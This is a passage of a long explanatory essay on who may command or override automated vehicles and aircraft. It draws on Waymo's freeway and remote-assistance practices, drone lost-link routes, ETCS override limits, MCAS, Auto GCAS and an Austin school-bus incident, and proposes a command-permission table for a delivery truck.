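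SFist reported that Waymo had received permission more than six weeks earlier, on 1 March, to use the freeways without a human driver. This contradicts The Washington Times, which wrote that the company had no such licence. But Waymo was still sending its cars onto Bay Area freeways only with a specialist on board, so the company's own rule trapped the cars. It had good reasons for the rule, since sending an empty car on its first driverless freeway trip at night because of a closure would not be a cautious test. But it had no plan for streets whose only other exit was a freeway. It could have kept driverless cars off those streets or had a driver ready nearby.

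Permission to use a road can change as often as the road does. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. It suspended them in May 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). On 30 July it announced their return after software updates that included routing changes, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Since California's order of 11 November, Waymo's driverless cars in the state have again been limited to surface streets, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

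A car that met the same closure would therefore have had a legal detour in October 2026 but not a month later. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says that losing the freeways could significantly change routes, trip lengths and fares. Losing them also changes which closures can trap a car. Whoever removes a road from a fleet's permitted network should rerun the planner with each remaining road closed in turn and look for places with no permitted route out.

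A detour that suits a car may also be physically impossible for a truck because it has a low railway bridge, a corner that is too tight, or a climb that an electric truck cannot manage on its remaining charge. A truck probably can't turn round on a two-lane road with traffic queuing behind it, so any detour has to start no later than the last junction before a bridge it may not be able to use.

Unlike the lone traveller in the mathematical problem, vehicles in a fleet can share what they discover. If ten trucks try the north bridge in turn without sharing what they find, they drive 120 km more in total than if they had gone south. If the first truck's report reaches the other nine before they leave, the extra distance is 12 km. But a single false report would send all ten trucks on a needless detour, so a report should expire unless another truck or the city confirms it.

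Sometimes no permitted route reaches the warehouse, and the truck needs another destination. The depot is the obvious choice because staff there can unload it. A second warehouse works only if it has space and somebody to receive the goods. Refrigerated food may spoil before the north bridge reopens. Airlines choose alternate airports in advance, and their planes often have to carry enough fuel to reach one if they cannot land as planned. Similarly, the truck's operator could keep a short list of places that have agreed to take its load, and the truck could keep enough charge in reserve to reach one of them.

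### Lost-link routes and return points

Drone operators have to choose alternatives in advance because they cannot send a new route while the radio connection is lost, and it may stay lost for the rest of the flight. They therefore store a lost-link route before take-off. It usually leads back to the base, where the operator can regain contact by direct radio. Small drones often have a simpler return-to-home function, which records the take-off point and steers the drone back to it.

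| Setting | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the routine starts | 30 seconds | Too short, and the drone turns back at every brief fade; at 20 m/s, it flies on for 600 m before it reacts |
| Return height | 60 m | A construction crane on the way now reaches 80 m |
| Return path | Straight line to the take-off point | The line crosses a hill, or airspace that has closed since take-off |
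| Return point | Where the drone took off | It took off from a boat, and the boat has moved |
| Final action | Land, or circle until the link returns | People are standing on the landing spot, or the battery runs out while the drone circles |

Most of these failures resemble the truck's outdated map because they come from data that was right at take-off. The truck can still receive a correction at km 5, but the drone can't receive one after its link has failed. If emergency officials then order a geofence around a fire, the drone may fly its stored path straight through the restricted area.

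While the link still works, the operator can reduce the risk by updating the lost-link route every time the main route changes. Long flights need a different return path for each leg, because a straight line home may be clear in the first minutes but blocked by a hill once the drone has flown around it. A drone that can sense obstacles can also climb over the crane. None of these measures helps if jamming blocks both the radio link and satellite positioning, because the drone then has no reliable position from which to follow its stored route.

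Wind can put the return point out of reach. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s through the air, has 25 minutes of battery, and has an 8 m/s wind behind it on the way out. Its ground speed is 28 m/s outbound and 12 m/s on the way back. If it turns round when the battery is half empty, it is 21 km away but can fly only 9 km back, so it comes down 12 km short. To get home it must turn back after 7.5 minutes, with 70% of its charge left, and even that leaves no reserve. A downwind landing site may be better than home, if the operator has stored one.

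The strongest reason to give a drone a fixed path is that other people can predict it. If air traffic controllers know where a drone will go when it has no link, they can move other aircraft out of its way. They cannot do this if the drone works out its own path, as the truck does with D* Lite. A short list of stored routes in a known order keeps most of this predictability and still gives the drone an alternative when the first path is blocked.

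### Fire Scout near Washington, August 2010

A lost-link route helps only if the aircraft follows it. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. It was meant to fly a preprogrammed route over the nearby Webster Field annex, according to NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space*. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off and that the helicopter veered northwest when it should have returned to base. A Navy spokesman said the return did not happen as planned, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

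The helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Its operators lost control for about 20 minutes, which led to alerts at the North American air defence command and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, according to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010). They regained control after switching to another ground control station, when the helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington.

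The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft deviate from its preprogrammed procedures. It restricted flights and developed a software change. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the error combined with a user's unfortunate action, so an operator may have put the software into a state its developers had not tested.

The Navy also pointed out that the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are weak evidence that the return routine works, because it runs only when the link fails. If the link had failed once every 50 hours, the routine would have run about 20 times, and a fault with a 1-in-20 chance of appearing in each run would have had a 36% chance of never appearing.

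The second ground station ended the incident because it did not depend on whatever had gone wrong with the first connection. This is a good argument for having a separate way to reach the aircraft. It is a weaker argument for manual flying because, in Defense Update's account, the crew reprogrammed the helicopter to turn back, and that single high-level command was enough once it got through.

### Part 108 and what an operator may command

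Manual flying has since become a point of dispute in US drone regulation. On 7 August 2025 the FAA published a proposed rule, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The summary in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) lists package delivery, agriculture and aerial surveying among the intended uses. Operators need individual waivers for such flights under the existing Part 107 until a final rule takes effect, according to Badgi's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026).

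The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the rule since 10 July and that the law set a deadline of 7 December. The government had missed an earlier target of 1 February, partly because of a shutdown and partly because the FAA reopened comments in January on how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and avoid each other. The final text may not differ much from the proposal. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quoted Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, in July as saying that the public version "is very much what's coming".

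Under the proposal, staff called flight coordinators would give drones high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling them directly, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). In road-vehicle terms, coordinators could dispatch a drone and give it remote assistance, but not drive it remotely. For example, a coordinator might send a delivery drone to another landing site, but could not steer it by hand around the crane.

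According to DLA Piper, commenters objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. A proposal published by DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a category of low-risk flights with a certificated remote pilot, who would fly manually or use simple preprogrammed routes. This makes sense for an inspection flight around one building, because the pilot has trained for the task and the drone stays close. It is less convincing for a delivery drone 15 km away. If the video is delayed by half a second, a drone flying at 20 m/s moves 10 m before the pilot sees where it was, and the pilot loses manual control immediately if the link drops. The drone then needs automation that can finish the flight alone, under either rule.

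The proposal would also limit where a drone can divert. The FAA would review and approve each area of operation. A coalition of commercial and recreational operators criticised this as another waiver system. According to an FAA fact sheet, an operator would need a permit for lower-risk work with a limited fleet and a certificate for higher-risk work. If a drone's only safe detour lies outside the approved area, its operator faces the same problem as Waymo did at the on-ramp in 2024. Before the first flight, an operator should therefore apply for an area that covers the lost-link routes and alternative landing sites as well as the planned deliveries.

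## Setting limits on who may override whom

Part 108 would limit what a flight coordinator may command, and the truck's designer has to set similar limits on every command the truck can receive. The main commands are to stop, slow down, take another route, continue past something that would normally stop the truck, and disable one of its functions. For each command, the designer decides who may give it, how much it may change, and when it stops applying.

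A mistaken command to stop, slow down or reroute can do harm, but the truck still checks the road ahead as usual. A "continue" command is more dangerous because it cancels the check that stopped the truck. A "disable" command can remove a check from every later decision until somebody restores it. A single "manual control" permission would give all these powers to people who need only one.

### Passing a stop point on the railway

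The European Train Control System (ETCS) tightly limits when a train may continue. It gives each train a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point called the end of authority. If the train runs past that point, the on-board computer applies the emergency brake, an intervention called a train trip. Sometimes a train has to pass the point, for example because a faulty detector makes an empty section of track look occupied.

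The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)* gives the procedure for passing an end of authority (EOA). The signaller issues a formal instruction for that specific EOA. The driver checks the speed limit, selects the override on the cab display and drives past the point, taking full responsibility for the train. The computer enables the override button only if the train is at or below a set speed and has validated data about itself. This applies even when software is driving the train, as it can on lines with the automatic train operation described in the European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*.

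When the driver selects the override, the computer suppresses the train trip and enforces a lower speed limit. A new movement authority ends the override. Otherwise, it lapses after a set time or distance, or once the train passes the old end of authority. If it lapses before the train reaches that point, the driver has to select it again.

The infrastructure manager chooses the national values, according to RSSB's *National Values Standard*, and the train receives them on entering the network, according to the European Railway Agency's *National values*. The ETCS specification sets defaults for trains without valid national values. The table compares these defaults with the Swedish values listed by Wåhlander (2015) in *Signal* and the German values published by the network operator DB Netz (2022). Level 2 sends movement authorities by radio. In Germany's version of Level 1, the driver follows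 lineside signals while ETCS supervises in the background.

| Setting | Default | Sweden, 2015 | Germany, Level 2, 2022 | Germany, Level 1, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed at which the driver can select the override | 0 km/h | 0 km/h | 40 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Speed ceiling while it is active | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Distance after which it lapses | 200 m | 100 m | 400 m | 400 m |
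| Time after which it lapses | 60 s | 60 s | 255 s | 255 s |

Under the Swedish values, drivers have to stop before selecting the override, which gives them time to check the instruction. German drivers can select it while moving, so a heavy freight train doesn't have to stop and start again. The speed limit matters more than this difference, because a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 88 m to stop from 40 km/h but 1.4 km from 160 km/h. Drivers can usually see 88 m ahead, so at the lower speed they can make up for some of the missing protection by watching the track.

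The distance and time limits guard against different mistakes. Without a distance limit, a driver could select the override too early and accidentally run past a nearer stop point. The time limit guards against a driver selecting the override and then waiting while the situation on the line changes. At 40 km/h a train covers 400 m in 36 seconds, and the German time limit affects only trains averaging less than about 6 km/h. Where trains change from Level 2 to an older German system, DB Netz cuts the limits to 5 m and 5 seconds so that an override hardly carries over from one system to the other.

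When the override lapses, the train remains without full supervision, usually in a mode called "staff responsible", in which the computer enforces a speed ceiling but the driver must make sure the line is clear. The train may run this way for up to 10 km in Sweden and any distance in Germany. If a truck designer copied the 400 m limit but not the speed ceiling that follows it, the truck would pass the barrier slowly and then drive onto the bridge at 50 km/h.

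The handbook also forbids drivers to use the override without the signaller's instruction, but the button can become available without one, so a driver who misheard could override the wrong stop point. Elsewhere, ETCS guards against accidental presses. For example, a driver who wants to overrule a check on the train's data must hold a button down for two seconds, according to the European Railway Agency's *Other procedures (OTH)*. This would not stop a driver who mistakenly believes the signaller has given permission. Because the truck receives its commands as data, its designer can require a code that the road authority issues for one named bridge and that expires.

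### Airbus and Boeing

Railway engineers can set a numerical value for every limit because a train can move in only a few ways. A pilot may have to bank, climb and slow down within seconds, and aircraft makers disagree about whether a computer should ever block a pilot's command.

In modern airliners, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers are also programmed with the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In normal operation, an Airbus does not bank beyond 67 degrees, pitch up beyond 30 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. It also limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls when this angle is too large. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the computers make the control wheel resist if the pilot banks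 beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

Airbus's defenders argue that a hard limit lets pilots use the aircraft's full performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, the captain flew the Airbus so slowly just before landing on the Hudson River that the stall protection was active, and all 155 people aboard survived. But the software also reduced the effect of his last nose-up command, so the wing produced less lift than it could have.

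Boeing's defenders reply that nobody can foresee every emergency. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the load an Airbus would permit, and landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive. This is good evidence that pilots sometimes need to exceed a limit, but it does not prove that protection would have made the outcome worse, because a protected aircraft might not have rolled into the dive.

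A hard limit also depends on accurate sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in position after it took off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the one correct sensor because its readings differed from the other two, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft still lost about 4,000 feet. The crew eventually regained full control by switching off some of the air data units, which disabled the protection. Crews therefore need a way to disable even a hard limit when it is wrong, and they need to know how to do so in advance.

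Crash statistics can't settle the dispute, because accidents are too rare and the aircraft differ in too many other ways. A designer can still use the arguments to decide which limits should be hard. A hard limit makes sense where the boundary is physical and nobody has a good reason to cross it. For example, no dispatcher needs the truck to take a bend with a 50 m radius at 80 km/h, which would require a sideways acceleration of about 1 g and tip it over. A limit that people can override makes more sense at a barrier, which may be left over from last week's roadworks.

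### MCAS

Boeing departed from its tradition on the 737 MAX. Its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so at high angles of attack they produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. The control column then feels lighter than the certification rules allow. Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

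Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after low-speed test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, giving the software about four times as much authority, and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS then relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, without the g-force check that could have stopped it from acting on a faulty reading.

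The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation, not to the total. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the switches on their control columns, MCAS reset itself and could act again five seconds after they released the switches. If a pilot undid 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the nose-down setting would grow by 1 degree per cycle and reach 4 degrees after four cycles, without any activation exceeding the limit.

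On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

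Both crews could override MCAS. The switches on the column interrupted it, and two cut-out switches disabled it completely. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had used the cut-out switches on the same aircraft and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed displays disagree. A US House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator, which is too slow when the software can do serious harm in less time.

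The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with new limits. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. This last limit would have helped even if the software had been wrong about everything else, because it depends on what the pilots can do.

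Comparing two sensors makes false activation rarer, but it also turns the system off when they disagree. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. If MCAS relied on one sensor, it would act falsely at that rate. With two sensors that fail independently, both would read falsely high on only one flight in 10 billion, but a disagreement would turn MCAS off on about two flights in 100,000. This trade-off is good for MCAS because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without it, but it would be poor for the truck's emergency braking, where one sensor's failure to detect an obstacle would keep the truck from stopping even if the other sensor detected it. It is also doubtful that sensors fail independently, given the two that froze near Bilbao.

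### Auto GCAS

Unlike MCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft has saved lives by overriding pilots. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns because the acceleration drains blood from the head. Others concentrate on a target and don't notice the ground. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS for such cases, and the Air Force began using it on the F-16 in 2014.

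Many times a second, the software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also calculates the path of a recovery, in which it would roll the wings level and pull up at about 5 g. It takes control only when waiting any longer would use up the recovery's safety margin above the ground, and it gives control back after the manoeuvre. The pilot can cancel the recovery. The Simplex architecture described earlier follows the same reasoning, with an advanced controller in place of the human pilot.

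In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet and broke the sound barrier while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up from below 9,000 feet, and he regained consciousness during the recovery. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. The exact number is open to argument because somebody has to judge whether each pilot would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt that this one would have.

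The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. Acting late keeps the system out of the pilot's way and also makes its decision more reliable. A conscious pilot who had seen the ground would nearly always have pulled up already, so the pilot's inaction is evidence that something is wrong. MCAS had no comparable evidence. It acted while the pilots were awake and pulling the other way, and their resistance caused it to start again.

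Auto GCAS relies on a stored map, as the truck does, but roads can close at an hour's notice and terrain rarely changes that fast. The truck could apply the same principle using its sensors instead of the map. If a remote assistant orders it to continue and its sensors detect no road surface ahead, it can follow the order until the last point at which it can still stop, then override the order and brake. The assistant would still control every decision that keeps the truck on solid ground.

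### What a passenger can command

A robotaxi passenger may be a tourist on a first ride, without the years of training that pilots complete before they may override anything. Passengers usually have one driving command, a "pull over" button in the car or the app. When a passenger presses it, the software looks for a place where the car can stop and drives there, rather than applying the brakes directly.

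The "pull over" button can work as intended and still leave passengers frightened. In Austin in 2025, Becky Navarro and her companions were in a Waymo car that had stopped, with traffic honking around them. According to IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*, Navarro said that the car had stopped on a busy expressway and would neither move nor let them out. Waymo replied that the passengers had pressed "pull over", that the car had stopped beside a pavement on a 30 mph road, and that two pulls on the handle would have opened the door. In both accounts, the passengers could stop the car but had to ask a support agent to make it drive on.

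A remote agent may have no more power over the car than the passenger. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, describes a ride in Phoenix during which Mike Johns's car circled a parking lot eight times while he worried about missing his flight. The agent told him over the car's speakers that she could not control the car but was trying to have it pull over, and told him to use his app. The problem took five to seven minutes to solve. At parking-lot speed, the car could have safely braked to a halt within seconds.

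Elliot Slade's ride in May 2026 was more dangerous. In *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026), Slade said that his car drove through cones into a construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and he heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential area. A "pull over" command would have depended on the same software that had just mistaken a closed lane for an open one. An immediate stop could have been safe in an empty closed lane, but not a few metres away in freeway traffic.

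The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica* describes passengers getting out in the street after a car took a wrong route, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no details of the controls they tried.

Railways have dealt with passengers' stop requests for much longer. On older trains, pulling the emergency handle applied the brakes at once, even in a tunnel full of smoke. Under current EU technical rules, a passenger's alarm stops a train immediately if it is leaving a platform, where someone may be caught in a door. Elsewhere, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm and can then choose a better place to stop. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes automatically, so the passenger's command takes effect unless the driver postpones it.

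A robotaxi could use the same default. At walking pace, it would stop where it was when asked. On a fast road, it would head for the nearest exit or shoulder. A remote assistant could choose a different place, but nobody could ignore the request. If the car had not found a place within a set distance, it would slow down and stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Without that limit, a car with faulty software might keep searching indefinitely.

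Since September 2022, EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has required makers of fully automated vehicles to give passengers a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle. But the automated driving system chooses where to stop, as it does with Waymo's button.

The UN's rules offer less so far. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping in cars with a driver, who can take over by steering or braking. It gives the other occupants no way to command the car. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a wider regulation that would include driverless vehicles. New UN regulations take about half a year to enter into force after a vote, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about January 2027. The United States does not apply UN regulations of this kind, and neither they nor the EU's rules would have covered the rides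 of Johns and Slade.

### Panic, error and hijacking

A company has reasons to keep people from giving some commands. A panicking passenger might stop a car in a fast lane, a tired remote assistant might let a truck drive past a barrier, and a hijacker with a stolen password might send a whole fleet the wrong way.

Limits meant to stop attackers can also keep out someone who needs to get in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to withstand forced entry. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not break the door down, and the crash in the French Alps killed all 150 people on board. An emergency code could open the door if the crew inside lost consciousness, but a person inside could block it, in case a hijacker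 had forced someone to reveal the code.

The door may still have prevented more deaths than it caused, since nobody can count the hijackings that never happened. But its designers had assumed that the danger would always be outside the cockpit. The autopilot's design reflected a similar assumption, as it accepted an altitude of 100 feet above the Alps without any check. A ground-collision system like the one on the F-16 would have left the co-pilot in charge and intervened only in the last part of the descent, although he could have cancelled it if it had kept the fighter's cancel switch. A limit that has to work against a hostile operator cannot let that operator switch it off, but the crew near Bilbao needed to be able to switch theirs off.

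No one rule resolves this conflict, but designers can often avoid it by limiting the effect of a command instead of refusing it. Suppose remote assistants tell trucks to continue past a barrier 1,000 times a year and are wrong in ten cases. If the designer forbids the command, 990 trucks wait unnecessarily. If the designer allows it only at walking pace, 1.5 m/s, each truck can stop within about a metre with the braking figures used earlier, so it needs to measure solid road only a few metres ahead, where even a small gap is easy to see. Covering 50 m at that pace takes 33 seconds instead of 4 at normal speed. Over the year, the limit adds about eight hours of driving time and makes the ten mistakes far less likely to kill anybody.

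Stopping should be the most firmly guaranteed command, at least for people in or beside the vehicle. They can see dangers that its sensors miss, and a false command from one of them can harm only that vehicle. But a single remote message could stop the whole fleet, and the outage in Wuhan showed how a mass stop affects a city. The designer can let any remote assistant stop one vehicle but require a second person's approval to stop more than a few at once.

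Permission to pass a barrier should expire automatically, because the truck then stops, which is usually the safer state at that point. A stop command should last until a person has checked that the truck can move safely and released it, because if the command expired, the truck would start moving again, perhaps with somebody underneath it.

The following table shows how these choices could apply to the delivery truck. The numbers are illustrative, and a designer would have to test them on the roads the truck uses. The table is for a truck that may carry a loader, and it doesn't cover how the truck verifies that a police officer or remote assistant is genuine.

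| Command | Who may give it | Limit | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone on board, police at the scene, a remote assistant | The truck first clears a railway crossing, bridge or junction, for at most 200 m, unless someone may be under it; a remote stop for more than five trucks needs a second person | When a person has checked the truck and released it |
| Slow down | The same people, the dispatcher and the city's traffic feed | It can only lower the truck's speed; hazard lights come on if the truck is much slower than the traffic | After 2 km or 10 minutes, unless somebody renews it |
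| Take another route | The dispatcher or a remote assistant | Only roads within the operational design domain that can take the truck's weight and height | On arrival, or when a road on the new route closes |
| Continue past a barrier | A remote assistant, with a code from the road authority | One named barrier, at walking pace, for 50 m; the truck refuses if it measures no solid surface ahead | After 50 m or 2 minutes, or when the authority withdraws the code; the truck then stops unless it has evidence that the road ahead is open |
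| Disable a faulty sensor or warning | A technician at the truck | One named function, never the brakes or steering; the truck may only creep to the nearest safe stopping place | After 30 minutes or at the next restart, whichever comes first |
| Disable the drive motors | Firefighters or police at the scene, or a technician | Only when the truck is stationary; lights, cameras and radio stay on | When a technician at the truck restores power |

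## Commanding a vehicle from outside: remote staff and emergency officials

Limits on commands do little good if nobody can reach the truck, or if remote staff give it a wrong answer. Both have happened with driverless cars. Outsiders knew little about the staff who guide such vehicles until February 2026, when US senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies and then published their replies in one file. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other replies came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

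### From the vehicle's question to its decision

Aurora gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck benefits from human judgment, so the north bridge is a fair test case. No two companies work in exactly the same way, but the letters describe a request in roughly these steps:

1. The truck detects the barrier, stops, and sends a question with images of its surroundings. It may add a plan of its own, such as turning into a side road.
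2. Software assigns the question to a free assistant. At Waymo, the assistant must hold a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The assistant studies the images and then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The truck compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows it, delays it or refuses it.
5. The assistant goes back to the pool, and the next question may come from any other vehicle.

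The fourth step exists because the road may have changed since the assistant looked at it. In one case cited in Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a path, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands. This precaution is useful for the truck, since permission to pass a barrier may arrive after the road authority has withdrawn it.

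Waymo's cars may request help from a remote assistant while they are still driving, even when they could proceed without it. Waymo reports that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies. Motional's cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they request help. If the assistant can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send somebody to it.

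Waymo's remote assistants do not watch a vehicle between its requests for help. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) therefore rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from beginning to end. If a vehicle misreads the road and does not detect the error, it sends no request, so the assistants have no occasion to correct it.

### Remote driving as a last resort

Six of the seven companies wrote that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla's staff can, but only after every other option has failed. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. The software also checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting their commands.

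The speed limit compensates for the delay in the video and the commands. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 m at 10 mph and 8.7 m at 65 mph. At 10 mph, a remote driver can leave a margin of a few metres around every obstacle, which is practical for clearing a junction but not for completing a trip.

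Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can make it roll forward at 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle, covering 15 m in about 17 seconds. The agent is doing part of the driving by deciding when the car moves and how far its wheels turn, although Waymo describes this as prompting the car. By February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training. Based on the earlier comparison of stopping places, moving a car this way is better than leaving it in a fast lane for a long wait, provided nobody is under it.

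### Staffing and delay

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half of its assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy.

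Waymo's other figures at least limit how much help each trip could get. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide about 706,000 minutes of attention a week. Waymo was providing over 400,000 trips a week, so a trip could receive at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time on average, even if no assistant was ever idle. The cars must therefore do nearly all their driving without help. They could still depend on it heavily, because a car that needs an answer only once in fifty trips may block a street until it gets one.

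Motional disclosed how the mix of its remote interactions has changed, but not how often they occur. In 2022 about 90% of them concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 the share was about 6%. This suggests that its software now steers round most of these obstacles. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew, so it doesn't show that remote interactions have become less frequent.

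The companies also differ in how long a message takes to travel. Markey's office collected these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | None |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | None |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | None |
| Zoox | None | 333 ms |

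Markey's office says the spread suggests that each company sets its own safety threshold, and criticises Waymo for the longer delay of its overseas staff. The extra 100 milliseconds each way would be a serious concern in remote driving, but it hardly matters for a stopped car waiting for advice, since Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" in total. Most of that is the assistant's reading time, and an answer that took ten seconds to prepare can be out of date however fast the network is. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

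A tired remote assistant may be a greater risk than a slow connection. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. The California State Assembly notes that the state limits remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period. That limit does not cover remote assistants, though an assistant who works all night can misread an image as easily as a remote driver can.

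### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". His office doubts these assurances because of an incident in Austin, Texas. Federal investigators give a preliminary account of it in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

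At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

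The car followed dangerous advice, so the assurance is false as a general claim, though it may still be true of the kind of advice the companies mostly had in mind. When an assistant suggests a path, the car can check whether anything is in the way, and Waymo promises in its letter that the software refuses unsafe paths. The Austin question was about a fact the software could not determine by itself. A clear lane beside the bus did not show whether children were about to cross it.

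Markey's office asks about two unlikely explanations for the assistant's wrong answer: that the assistant had no US driving licence, and that a slow connection delivered outdated images. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, according to NTSB, and Markey's office found Waymo staff without US licences only overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second would explain little, because the bus's signals were still active as the car drove off. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it covered two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not tell which the assistant meant.

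A designer can make such an error less dangerous by letting the car keep its own evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 95%, and assistants give the wrong answer once in a hundred. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%.$$

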